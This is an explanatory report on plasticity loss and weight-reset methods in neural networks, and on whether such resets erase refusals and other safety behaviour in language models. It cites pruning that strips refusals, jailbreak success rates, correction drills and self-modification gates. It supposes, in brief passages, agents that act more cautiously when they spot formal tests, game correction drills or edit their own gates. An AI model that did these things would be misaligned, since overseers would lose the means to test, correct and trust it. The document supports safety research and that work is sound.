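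Two related methods leave out the noise. L2 Init, from *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023), adds a penalty to the loss that pulls each weight towards its value at the start of training. Weights that matter for the current task move back less than the rest. Soft Weight Rescaling, from *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2025), scales the weights down at each step in a way that provably keeps their size bounded.

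*Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a more selective method, proposed by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues in 2025, that resets individual weights instead of whole units. It measures a weight's utility as either its absolute size, |w|, or |w·g|, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. It then sets the selected weights to new random values or to the mean of the initial distribution, which is usually zero.

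The second measure, utility, estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.01 has a utility of 0.005, and a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 2 has a utility of 0.02. Resetting the smaller weight first would therefore remove the one with the larger estimated effect on the loss. The estimate applies only to the data that produced the gradient, so a weight that matters for other inputs can have a low utility.

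### Re-warming the learning rate

If large weights have made the steps too small, developers can restore the step size without changing the weights' directions. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) rescale each layer's weights to their original norm after every update. They also raise the learning rate, either on a schedule or when a statistical test detects a shift in the loss, and then lower it again. In a scale-invariant network, neither the rescaling nor the higher learning rate changes any output, so behaviour changes only through the larger training steps that follow.

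They tested this on networks trained first on 10% or 50% of a set of small photographs, and then on all of them. Such networks normally end up less accurate than those trained on all the data from the start. With re-warming, the final accuracy was the same in every case. Without the rescaling, the networks changed their internal features less in the second phase, and some of the accuracy gap remained.

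In Atari games, raising the learning rate also caused a temporary drop in performance, but agents recovered faster than they did from resets and ended with higher scores in most games. However, a single cycle of learning-rate decay worked about as well. When the agents made more updates per observation, repeatedly raising the learning rate made some of them unstable, and stopping the cycles early gave better results.

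Re-warming would be convenient for corrections because new corrective data would probably shift the loss and trigger it automatically. But large steps damaged existing abilities in the overtrained language models that Springer and colleagues studied.

### Why unit resets miss attention layers

ReDo, continual backpropagation and self-normalized resets all look for idle units, but attention heads have no obvious idle state. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so a head that has collapsed onto one position looks as active as any other by total weight. Resetting units in a transformer's feedforward layers changes the signals that later heads receive, but not the query and key matrices that produce their attention scores.

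Methods that act on every weight do change these matrices. Suppose an attention head scores one position 8 and another 0, so the first gets 99.97% of its attention. Halving both the query and the key matrix divides the scores by four, to 2 and 0, and the first position's share falls to 88%. The share also becomes about 300 times as sensitive to small changes in the scores, so training can change it again.

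Lyle and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic. Keeping the weights at their original norm helped it generalise, until they added layer normalisation. The added layers made the inputs to the attention head much larger, and its attention became too concentrated to train well. The network failed completely on new problems, despite a high effective learning rate. Applying weight decay to the normalisation layers' scale parameters fixed this.

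Unit resets can still be useful in transformers, which also contain ordinary layers. Farias and Jozefiak report that their method did well on small vision and language transformers, but Liu and Mou found that ReDo helped moderately on image tasks and worked less well on language tasks.

### Whether a better reading means better learning

Some remedies automatically improve a metric, even if they don't restore the network's ability to learn. Just after a ReDo reset, a recycled unit has random incoming weights and will probably fire on many inputs, so it no longer counts as dormant. But its outgoing weights are zero, so it doesn't yet affect the network's output. The share of dormant units falls whether or not later training makes use of the unit. Rescaling also returns the weight norm to its original value even in a network full of dead units.

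Robine and colleagues compared several remedies on two image sequences. The accuracies below are averages over the last tasks in each sequence, and the dormant share is from the end of the growing sequence.

| Method | Accuracy, two-class ImageNet tasks | Accuracy, sequence growing to 100 classes | Dormant units, growing sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.0% | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| ReDo | 81.7% | 72.7% | 62.3% |
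| Shrink-and-perturb | 88.3% | 75.5% | 19.5% |
| L2 Init | 87.2% | 76.9% | 5% or less |
| Continual backpropagation | 88.8% | 76.7% | 5% or less |
| Full reset before each task | not reported | 76.6% | 5% or less |

On the growing sequence, the dormancy and accuracy results agree. ReDo, which is meant to reduce dormant units, ended with more of them than ordinary training and learned less well. The full resets did well partly because the network could train again on all the earlier classes after each reset.

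On the ImageNet tasks, shrink-and-perturb was 6.6 percentage points more accurate than ReDo, even though it left many units silent and ReDo nearly eliminated units that never fire. Under ReDo, many units fired on 75–95% of inputs, so they had become almost linear and added little. The comparison also depends on how idleness is measured, because by the dormancy score ReDo had the second-highest share of idle units on these tasks. Part of the accuracy gap may come from the learning rate, which the researchers tuned separately for shrink-and-perturb but not for ReDo. The learning rate cannot easily explain the whole gap, since continual backpropagation used the same one as ReDo and reached 88.8% accuracy.

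Dohare and colleagues found similar mismatches between the metrics and learning on the shuffled digits. Weight decay increased the share of dead units and lowered the effective rank, but the network kept more of its plasticity. Networks trained with shrink-and-perturb also had a lower rank than those trained ordinarily, but learned much better. Dropout made plasticity loss worse while leaving weight size, dead units and rank about the same. Plasticity can therefore change without a matching change in these metrics. Continual backpropagation improved all three metrics and learned best, which suggests that they are informative in combination.

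Developers should therefore test a remedy by running a probe task before and after it, using the metrics as supporting evidence. A special remedy may also add little. Klein and colleagues conclude that general regularisation often works better than methods designed for plasticity. In Robine and colleagues' ImageNet test, batch normalisation with weight decay reached 88.8% without resets. Adding ReDo or shrink-and-perturb to that network made no clear difference, while continual backpropagation improved the result by half a point.

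| Remedy | Trigger | Weights changed | Immediate change in outputs | Need for old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | Fixed schedule | All redrawn at random | Outputs become arbitrary | High, unless the old network can serve as a teacher |
| Last-layer reset | Fixed schedule | Last layer or layers redrawn | Outputs become arbitrary, but the earlier features survive | High, though less than for a full reset |
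| ReDo | Dormancy score at or below τ at a regular check | Unit's incoming weights redrawn, outgoing weights set to zero | None on the sampled inputs if τ is zero; usually small if τ is low | None, apart from a sample of inputs |
| Continual backpropagation | Lowest utility in the layer, at a fixed replacement rate | As in ReDo, with the average contribution moved to biases | Usually small | None |
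| Self-normalized resets | Silence unusually long for that unit | Incoming weights and bias redrawn, outgoing weights set to zero | None on recent inputs, where the unit was silent | None |
| Shrink-and-perturb | Arrival of new data, or every step in small doses | All shrunk, with noise added | Lower confidence; large if λ is small or γ is large | Low for small doses, higher for large ones |
| L2 Init | Every step | All pulled towards their initial values | Slight at each step | None |
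| Selective weight reinitialization | Low utility of a single weight | That weight redrawn or set to the initial mean | Small if the utility estimate is right | None for \|w\|; some labelled data for \|w·g\| |
| Learning-rate re-warming | Schedule, or a shift in the loss | All rescaled to their original norm | None in a scale-invariant network; larger changes follow in training | None to apply it, but useful during the larger steps |

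## Whether resets preserve safety-relevant behaviour

Most targeted reset rules choose what to erase by measuring how much each unit or weight contributes on a sample of data. The units and weights that produce safety-relevant behaviour may contribute little on ordinary data, because that behaviour matters only in rare situations. A rule that restores plasticity well could therefore erase them.

### A unit that fires on one prompt in 10,000

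In a constructed example, one unit in a language model has an activation of 5 on harmful requests and 0 on everything else, and one prompt in 10,000 is a harmful request. The unit's average activation is 0.0005. If the average across its layer is 0.5, its dormancy score is 0.001. ReDo with a threshold of 0.01 would reset the unit, and the model would lose whatever the unit contributed to refusing.

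The unit is not reset if harmful requests make up a large enough share of the sample. If that share is p and the layer's average stays at 0.5, the unit's score is 5p/0.5, or 10p. The score exceeds the reset threshold of 0.01 when more than one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. At 1% harmful prompts, the score is 0.1, ten times the threshold.

With a small sample of real traffic, whether ReDo resets the unit depends on chance. A sample of 256 prompts has only a 2.5% chance of containing a harmful request. If it contains one, the unit scores about 0.04 and is not reset. Otherwise the unit scores exactly zero, and ReDo resets it even at a threshold of zero. That reset changes the outputs on harmful requests but not on the sampled prompts.

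Continual backpropagation would probably replace the unit too, because its running average of usefulness is also close to zero. *PRIME* describes a method called ReSiN, which resets a unit only if it is inactive and receives almost no gradient. This spares inactive units that still receive a larger gradient, but a ReLU unit that is inactive on harmless prompts gets no gradient from them either. Self-normalized resets do better because they compare each unit with its own past. If the threshold is the 99th percentile of the unit's usual inactive periods, they would reset this unit only after about 46,000 prompts in a row without activity. They would still reset it by mistake about once in a million prompts, and more often if harmful requests became rarer.

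Real models contain units that help them refuse. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) defines safety neurons as feedforward units that push the model's activations along a "refusal direction", which is linked to refusing. Each unit processes one token position at a time, so it cannot compare words to find the harmful one and can only transform a safety signal already present in the activations. The definition depends on what a unit writes to the activations, not on how often it fires, so safety neurons are not necessarily dormant on everyday prompts.

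### Where refusal sits in the weights

Resetting the wrong unit hardly matters if thousands of units support a refusal, but the danger is greater when the behaviour depends on few weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama2-chat models that matter for refusing but not for much else. They scored each weight by |w·g|, its value multiplied by its gradient, on two datasets, one of harmful requests with refusals and one of ordinary instructions. They selected the weights that ranked high only on the refusals.

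The model originally refused every harmful request, but it failed to refuse over 90% of them after fewer than 3% of its weights were set to zero in this way. Its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Removing a random 10% of the weights, by contrast, pushed accuracy below 50% and also made the model noticeably less safe. Damage from random changes would therefore probably show up in everyday performance, but a more selective change could remove refusals and be much harder to notice.

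Wei and colleagues' search closely resembles selective weight reinitialization, which can use the same score but resets the lowest-ranked weights. If developers calculated the scores on everyday data alone, weights that matter only for refusing would tend to rank low, and nothing in the rule would protect them from being reset. The rule might not select the weights that Wei and colleagues found, because those weights only had to fall outside the top of the everyday ranking, not rank lowest.

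Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, ran an experiment that is close to a partial reset. They copied some of the weights of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. The result is nearly the same as a safety-trained model in which the remaining weights have returned to their earlier values. In their largest test, they used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model RealSafe-R1-7B refuses and its counterpart answers, so the first and last rows of this table follow from the choice of prompts:

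| Weights from the safety-trained model | Weights at their earlier values | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 100 |
| Feedforward layers | Attention layers | 61 |
| Second half of the network | First half | 44 |
| First half of the network | Second half | 24 |
| Attention layers | Feedforward layers | 8 |
| None | All | 0 |

Returning the feedforward weights to their earlier values removed 92 of the 100 refusals. This suggests that resetting single units could weaken refusals, because such resets act mainly on the feedforward layers in a transformer. Resetting the later layers also looks risky, since only 24 refusals remained without the safety-trained second half. However, a typical unit reset changes far fewer weights and replaces them with random values instead of earlier ones. Results for a second pair of models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, also pointed to the feedforward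 weights, but they came from at most 30 prompts per test.

The effects of separate resets are not additive. Zong and colleagues divided the feedforward weights into seven blocks of four layers and added the safety-trained blocks one at a time. The model refused 64 of 100 prompts with six blocks in place and 61 with all seven. Refusal also depends on how the blocks work with the rest of the network. With all seven blocks, the model failed to refuse 39 prompts because its attention layers differed from those of the safety-trained model.

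Other evidence suggests that safety is not cleanly separated from other abilities in a model's weights. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models. They found the main directions in which alignment had changed each model's weights, then fine-tuned the models further on either maths problems or harmful answers. The updates from both kinds of training overlapped with those directions to a similar extent. Keeping only the part of an update that lay along those directions increased maths ability or harmfulness more than keeping a random part of the same size. Removing that part from an update based on mixed data reduced ability and harmfulness together.

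These results are compatible with the sparse safety weights found in Llama2-chat, because a small set of weights can be necessary for refusing even if no direction in weight space affects only safety. Wei and colleagues also found that removing the weights with the highest safety scores, whether or not ordinary tasks needed them, cut general accuracy to about 35%. Any list of "safety weights" will therefore probably leave out some that matter or include many that the model needs for other work.

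### Noise in every weight

Shrink-and-perturb adds noise to the whole network, so experiments with random noise are a better guide to its effects. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions and tested them on 80 harmful requests. They scaled the noise to each layer, so a setting of 0.1 changes a layer's weights by a tenth of their overall size. The models stayed about as safe as before up to a certain distance, beyond which safety collapsed. The width of this safe region, which they call a "safety basin", varied between models.

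General ability instead declined gradually from the start. A developer who increased the noise until ability had dropped by a tolerable amount could not tell from that drop whether the model was still inside the basin.

*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a more gradual loss of safety in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded, according to two judge models, and the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text.

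| Change to the weights | Perplexity | Attack success, HarmBench judge | Attack success, Llama Guard judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| Weak noise | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Medium noise | 13.9 | 15.7% | 15.3% |
| Strong noise | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, hardly affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. But according to the HarmBench judge, it reduced safety more than noise that more than doubled the perplexity. The effect on safety depends on the kind of change as well as its size, and perplexity is a poor guide to how much safety remains.

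Tolerance of noise is weaker evidence that safety-relevant behaviour would survive unit resets. Noise at a setting of 0.1 changes a typical weight by about a tenth, so the constructed unit would probably still respond strongly to harmful requests. A reset removes that response completely, even though it leaves most other weights unchanged and could change the weights less overall.

### Inactive but recoverable safety mechanisms

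A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may still be able to refuse them. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, studied models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Two of them, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave harmful responses to 29% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard test. A defence that changes only the prompt, not the weights, reduced this to 1% in both, so the models must already have been able to refuse. The defence also lowered their accuracy on maths problems by 11 percentage points.

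The researchers suspected that reasoning was masking the safety mechanism. They removed weights that ranked high on reasoning problems but not on safety examples, and both models became clearly safer. Removing a random 20% instead made no difference, unlike in Llama2-chat, perhaps because the reasoning models had less safety to lose. Masking is a plausible explanation for the improvement, but removing reasoning weights might instead have made the answers too poor for a judge to count as harmful.

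A model that loses its refusals through fine-tuning can recover them with very little training. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new identity raised the success rate of attacks to 99.8%. Training it on ten safety examples restored its refusals.

An inactive mechanism is easy to recover only while its weights are intact. If its units are silent, a reset rule based on dormancy overwrites them as spare capacity. Developers who reset such a model before trying to recover its refusals could then have to retrain it for longer. However, resetting overactive units might make a model safer, as removing the reasoning weights did.

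### Resets on language models so far

No one appears to have published an experiment that applies a plasticity reset to a safety-trained language model and compares its safety before and after. Two papers from 2026 come close by resetting parts of language models to help them learn.

*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) studies fine-tuned models that are so confident in certain tokens that reinforcement learning changes them little. The method shrinks the fine-tuning changes throughout the model, then resets the units that contribute most to the overconfident tokens to their values in the base model. Afterwards, the model's predictions are less certain and it responds better to reinforcement learning. The same method could be risky for a safety-trained model, because a refusal may begin with a highly confident token and the base model's values may date from before safety training.

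*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reset parts of the attention layers in Pythia-70M, a small model without safety training, after long training. Resetting the query and key weights restored learning in all six runs, while resetting the value and output weights restored it in none. If the same repair works in larger models, it would not change the feedforward weights, which carried most of the refusals in the experiment by Zong and colleagues. But the attention weights in that experiment had returned to earlier trained values. Random query and key weights would scramble what every head attends to, so the model would need retraining before use.

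### The training after a reset

A network can also become less safe as it relearns. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, asked which harmless training examples reduce safety the most. They calculated the size of the gradient for each of 15,000 ordinary instructions, then fine-tuned two models on different sets of 3,000. The table shows how often attacks on each model succeeded.

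| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Closest to the median gradient | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Many of the high-gradient examples required very short answers, where an aligned model would normally write at length. Training on them also moved the models' predictions closer to those of the original pretrained models, which fits the elasticity that Ji and colleagues described. Selecting the smallest gradients preserved safety even better, but lowered performance on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The method needs no safety data.

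The filter would be awkward to use during a correction, however. If the log-file agent almost never asks before deleting, an example of asking first has a large gradient, so the filter would tend to discard it unless developers exempted the corrective data. The filter may also become less useful just after a large reset, when the network does badly on nearly everything and most examples have large gradients.

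### Agents that act while they relearn

*Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) tests how resets affect safety in reinforcement learning. It points out that an agent loses all its knowledge of which states to avoid when it is reset, and may keep entering those states until it relearns to avoid them.

Their method, reset ensembles, trains several agents side by side and resets them in turn. In each situation, every agent proposes an action, and the agent that has gone longest without a reset estimates how good each action is. The program then chooses at random, favouring actions with higher estimates. Suppose there are two agents, with estimates of 10 for the experienced agent's action and 4 for the newly reset agent's. If the program divides the estimates by 2 and then converts them into probabilities with the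 softmax formula, it chooses the experienced agent's action about 95% of the time.

For safety tasks, the choice also accounts for each action's estimated risk. Kim and colleagues tested this in three Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated robot must reach goals or press buttons and incurs a cost when it enters a hazard. The comparison agents used WCSAC, an algorithm that tries to keep this cost below a limit. Plain resets slightly improved the robot's final performance but sharply increased its costs during training. Reset ensembles performed better than plain resets and kept costs during training much lower. These tests show that a reset can remove learned caution even when it improves an agent's performance.

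Some risk remains because a newly reset agent still has a small chance of acting. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) removes that chance by using two networks, only one of which acts. The other learns from the active network's experience and from stored data. At fixed intervals the networks swap roles, and AltNet resets the one that has just stopped acting, which then has a full interval to relearn before it acts again.

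On four simulated robot tasks with one update per observation, performance collapsed after plain resets and dropped sharply after resets in an ensemble, while AltNet avoided such drops. Averaged over training, AltNet scored about 6% higher than reset ensembles. It did nearly as well when its two networks each had half the usual number of parameters, so the method need not double the size of the system. But cutting the number of stored observations from 1 million to 400,000 noticeably reduced performance.

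AltNet also worked with PPO, which keeps no store of old experience. On a simulated ant-like robot, the combination scored nearly twice as high as PPO alone. This result is more relevant to language models, which developers also train with PPO. However, Maheshwari and colleagues measured only task performance, not violations of a safety constraint. A network that learns from a cautious partner may see few examples of what its partner avoids, so it could take over with good general skills but be poor at recognising the dangers.

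### Comparing the safeguards

Developers could adapt AltNet's principle by resetting a copy of an agent while the old version keeps working. They would still need to protect the copy's safety-relevant behaviour or restore it. Each way of doing so has a cost:

| Safeguard | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to a trusted checkpoint | The agent loses what it has learned since, including later corrections | The fault may already be in the checkpoint |
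| Exempt protected weights | Developers must find the weights, and fewer remain for restoring plasticity | The protected weights may preserve a mistaken behaviour |
| Replay safety data | Developers must collect the examples and train on them | Rare cases may be missing, or old examples may teach the fault again |
| Re-test before use | The new version has to wait | The tests may miss the behaviour that was lost |

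Resetting to a trusted checkpoint is the most predictable choice, because developers have already tested the whole network in that state. The checkpoint should date from after safety training. A gentler option would be to use L2 Init to pull the weights towards the checkpoint during later training. This might help preserve safe behaviour, since Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuned models stayed safe as long as they remained inside the safety basin. However, it would also make it harder to apply any correction that requires moving the weights away from the checkpoint.

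Exempting weights from change to preserve safety has had mixed results in ordinary fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety and trained Llama2-7B-chat on harmless instructions. Freezing about two-thirds of all the weights reduced the attack success rate from 53% to 23% with ten training examples, but only from 94% to 89% with 100. They suggest that training creates new routes around the frozen weights. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* reports much better results from freezing whole layers, though with only ten training examples. Attacks succeeded 79.6% of the time when the bottom three layers were frozen and 1.2% of the time when the bottom six were.

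Protected weights can also hold mistakes. In Zong and colleagues' experiment, the feedforward weights that led the model to refuse 61 harmful prompts also made it refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts that the researchers had chosen to reveal unnecessary refusals. If the log-file agent had learned during safety training to keep every log, even those that privacy rules require it to delete, protecting the weights responsible would preserve behaviour that its developers needed to correct.

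Replaying safety data restores behaviour without anyone having to find the right weights. Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful data alone destroyed a model's safety, while fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and safe data preserved it. Ordinary logs would be a poor source of safety data, because 100,000 prompts would contain only about ten harmful ones at the rate in the constructed example. Developers would have to assemble the examples deliberately, but could then also use them when scoring units for a reset, which would have prevented the reset of the unit in the constructed example.

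Developers need to re-test the model whichever of these safeguards they use, but old tests can give false reassurance. Peng and colleagues found that slightly changing a model's weights stopped many jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) from working, because attackers had tuned them to the original weights. A reset model could therefore pass an old set of jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to new ones. Re-testing also needs to include adversarial attacks as well as plain harmful requests. Removing less than 1% of the weights in Llama2-7B-chat made it much more vulnerable to such attacks, while its general accuracy stayed above 53%. The number of tests also limits what developers can conclude. If a reset model refuses all of 300 randomly chosen harmful requests, they can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than 1% of such requests.

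## Testing correctability directly, and what is known of deployed systems

Developers could measure correctability directly by trying to correct a copy of the model. Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a basic version, the corrective-batch sensitivity test, in which an auditor trains the agent on a fixed batch of corrective data and measures how far its behaviour, output scores or internal activations change. They propose it for self-modifying agents, but it would work equally well on an agent that only keeps training.

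### A correction drill

For the log-file agent, a full drill might have six steps:

1. Copy the current checkpoint, along with an early checkpoint from just after safety training to serve as a baseline.
2. Test both copies on several hundred requests that do not appear in the corrective data, and record how often each behaves as the correction requires.
3. Train both copies on the same corrective examples, in the same order and for the same number of steps.
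4. Repeat the tests, adding requests that the correction should not affect.
5. Train both copies on some ordinary data and test them again to see whether the correction lasts.
6. Discard the copies.

If the same training raises the rate of asking in held-out cases from 20% to 80% for the baseline but only from 20% to 50% for the current checkpoint, the training's effect has halved.

The drill has to teach something neither copy already does. Developers could use a harmless new rule, such as quoting a ticket number before restarting a server. Or they could give both copies a fault and then remove it, as researchers did in the misalignment experiments. Wang, Dorchen and Jin call such exercises counterfactual update tests, in which the agent must adopt a new constraint or unlearn a behaviour within fixed limits on examples and computing. Removing a fault is closer to a real correction, but a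 copy that has lost plasticity may pick up the fault less thoroughly and so have less to unlearn.

The copies should start from the same level of behaviour, because a model that rarely asks can seem slow to correct even if it is highly plastic. If the baseline started at 20% and the current checkpoint at 2%, a shift in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that raised the baseline to 80% would raise the checkpoint only to 25%. Developers can avoid this by choosing a rule that both copies follow equally often at the start, or by briefly training them to the same level.

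Several runs with different random seeds are necessary because a single result may be luck. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the difference between two checkpoints' averages has a standard error of about 5 points with five runs per checkpoint. A 10-point decline would then be barely distinguishable from chance. With 20 runs per checkpoint, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points.

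Training another pair of copies on neutral answers can also show how much of the change would follow from any training at all. The neutral answers, and any new corrective examples used in later drills, should be as long as the original corrective answers, since length alone can alter a model's response. Running the drill at a few learning rates helps separate minor problems from serious ones. If weight growth has only made the training steps too small, a higher learning rate may be enough to correct the model.

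A copy could also pass by asking permission for everything, so the tests should include requests where asking is unnecessary, such as clearing temporary files, as well as checks of general ability and refusals. Developers could test how well the correction generalises with metamorphic tests, which Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* suggests for models that keep changing. These tests check that a behaviour stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, an agent that has learned to ask before deleting log files should do so at any time of day.

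When a drill goes badly, developers should check the training loss on the corrective data. If the loss fell normally, lost plasticity is probably not the cause.

Chan warns that models may overfit to evaluations that developers run repeatedly, especially if the results become part of the learning signal. Discarding the copies keeps the drill out of the deployed agent's training. Overfitting could still occur if developers repeatedly choose the training methods that produce the best drill results, so they should keep some drills in reserve. Drills should also vary because an agent that easily learns to quote ticket numbers might still fail to unlearn a habit that months of reward have reinforced.

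### Floors, reserves and gates

Wang, Dorchen and Jin also want correction tests to restrict how an agent may change itself. Under a *learnability floor*, the agent would reject any self-modification that pushes its response to correction below a threshold. Each modification would have to pass two gates, one checking that the agent stays at least as useful and the other that it stays teachable. They say the threshold should suit the domain but do not suggest a value. If an agent fell below the floor, the system could trigger a limited repair, such as resetting selected units or adding a fresh adapter.

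They would also set aside a *plasticity reserve*, capacity that ordinary training cannot use up. For example, developers could attach a small adapter to the log-file agent and train it only on corrections. The reserve might still fail if the rest of the network no longer supplied the information it needed. In the earlier regression counterexample, two inputs activate no hidden units, so an adapter placed after those units would receive only zeros for both inputs and could not tell them apart. Developers would therefore have to test the reserve with drills as well.

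The gates need protection from the agent, because if it can edit the code that enforces them, they become another thing for it to optimise. Wang, Dorchen and Jin list possible defences, including monitors that the agent cannot alter, outside approval, hardware limits and cryptographic logs, but concede that each has limitations. The log-file agent is harder to protect the gates from, because the servers it manages might hold the drill's test cases and the records of past decisions.

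An agent could also get past a gate without tampering with it. If drill results influence its training, it may learn to do well on drills without becoming easier to correct in general. Developers who control the training procedure have an easier task than those who let an agent modify itself, because they can run drills on machines the agent cannot reach and keep the results out of its reward.

For self-modifying agents, Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose adding a section on "Assessed Correctability" to model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. The section would include the results of correction tests, evidence that the model still represents safety-relevant concepts, the size of any reserve, and whether the agent can edit its own gate. If an agent failed the correction tests, they would consider it unsafe to deploy without further correction or constraint,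 even if it behaved well. Their toy experiment does not test any of these proposals.

### Deciding when to run a drill

A drill requires much more computing than most metrics. Twenty runs on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 10 million tokens of training for one checkpoint, plus the tests. Chan points out that current safety evaluations take too many resources to run continually, and calls for fast ones that need few resources. A compromise would be to calculate metrics on every checkpoint and run a drill only when one looks bad.

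Optimization readiness would suit this role because developers can calculate it on the drill's corrective examples without training a copy. When Wang and colleagues calculated each metric from the same small number of examples, readiness was still the best at ranking checkpoints of their small networks, but they did not test it on corrections.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap screen that Anthropic has tried for a different problem, misuse by users. The AI model Claude writes a short safety assessment of each conversation right after it responds, including a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, the assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

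A screen's value depends heavily on how rare the problem is and how often the screen raises false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 200 checkpoints, 10 have lost correctability. A metric that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the healthy ones would give 9 true warnings and about 28 false ones. The other rows of the table show the results with the misuse screen's error rates, and with only one bad checkpoint.

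| Bad checkpoints out of 200 | Share detected | False-alarm rate | True warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 15% | 9 | About 28 |
| 10 | 78% | 1% | About 8 | About 2 |
| 1 | 90% | 15% | About 1 | About 30 |

In the first case, about three in four warnings are false. The metric would still help developers decide when to run a drill, because they would need fewer than 40 drills instead of 200. But a warning would be a poor reason to reset the agent straight away, since most resets would be unnecessary and each could erase safety-relevant behaviour.

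The metric also misses one bad checkpoint. If the checkpoints come from the same agent over time, the next reading may reveal the problem, but if the metric doesn't respond to a particular kind of damage, later readings will probably miss it too. Developers should therefore run some drills on a fixed schedule, whatever the metrics show.

To measure a metric's error rates, developers would have to run drills on many checkpoints of their own agent, including healthy ones. Rates from another network may not carry over, because the relationship between a metric and plasticity can reverse between settings. Even then, the estimates would be rough. If a metric flagged 9 of 10 bad checkpoints, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 56% to nearly 100%, even if the checkpoints were independent.

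### Evaluating a model that keeps changing

The urgency of this work depends on whether deployed systems keep training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence for a language model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers may use feedback to train a new version, but they can evaluate it before release, and the results stay valid until the next version. If the weights keep changing during use, the results soon stop applying to the deployed model.

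The analysis uses the example of a coding assistant that updates its weights when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some users who object to a refusal are security professionals with a legitimate purpose. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it may gradually refuse less often, even without an attack. It might also learn to recognise formal tests and behave more cautiously in them than in ordinary use.

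An agent that stores what it learns in a separate memory is easier to correct, because developers can delete a harmful document. If the agent learns by updating its weights, they have to train the harmful pattern out, and loss of plasticity could make that harder.

One proposed response is a drift bound, which limits how far a model may move from its evaluated state before it needs a new evaluation. A bound on behaviour alone could miss a loss of correctability, so a poor drill result would be a useful second trigger for re-evaluation.

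The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests separating stable components that hold safety behaviours from plastic components that learn from use. This protects existing behaviour from change, whereas a plasticity reserve protects the capacity to change. If the stable components had learned a mistake, developers would have to unlock them to correct it.

### Systems that already learn from use

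According to the Oxford analysis, continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models as of January 2026. Cursor, which makes a code editor, was already training a narrower model, Tab, on its users' behaviour. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a training loop that rewards accepted suggestions and penalises rejected ones. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and -0.25 for a rejected one, so showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

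By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar approach for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how each cycle collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts the users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

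At that pace, an agent would produce the 200 checkpoints in the alarm example in about six weeks, with a false warning roughly every day and a half. The drills might still be practical, because ten million training tokens is less than 1% of the data Composer collects in one cycle. However, realistic examples for an agent could be much longer than 500 tokens.

Composer's weights may not learn from users for long enough to lose much plasticity. Cursor built Composer 2.5, announced in May 2026, on the same open checkpoint as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This suggests that the new version started from that checkpoint rather than from the weights that had learned from users. If so, each major release fully resets the weights to the checkpoint, and plasticity loss can accumulate for only one release cycle.

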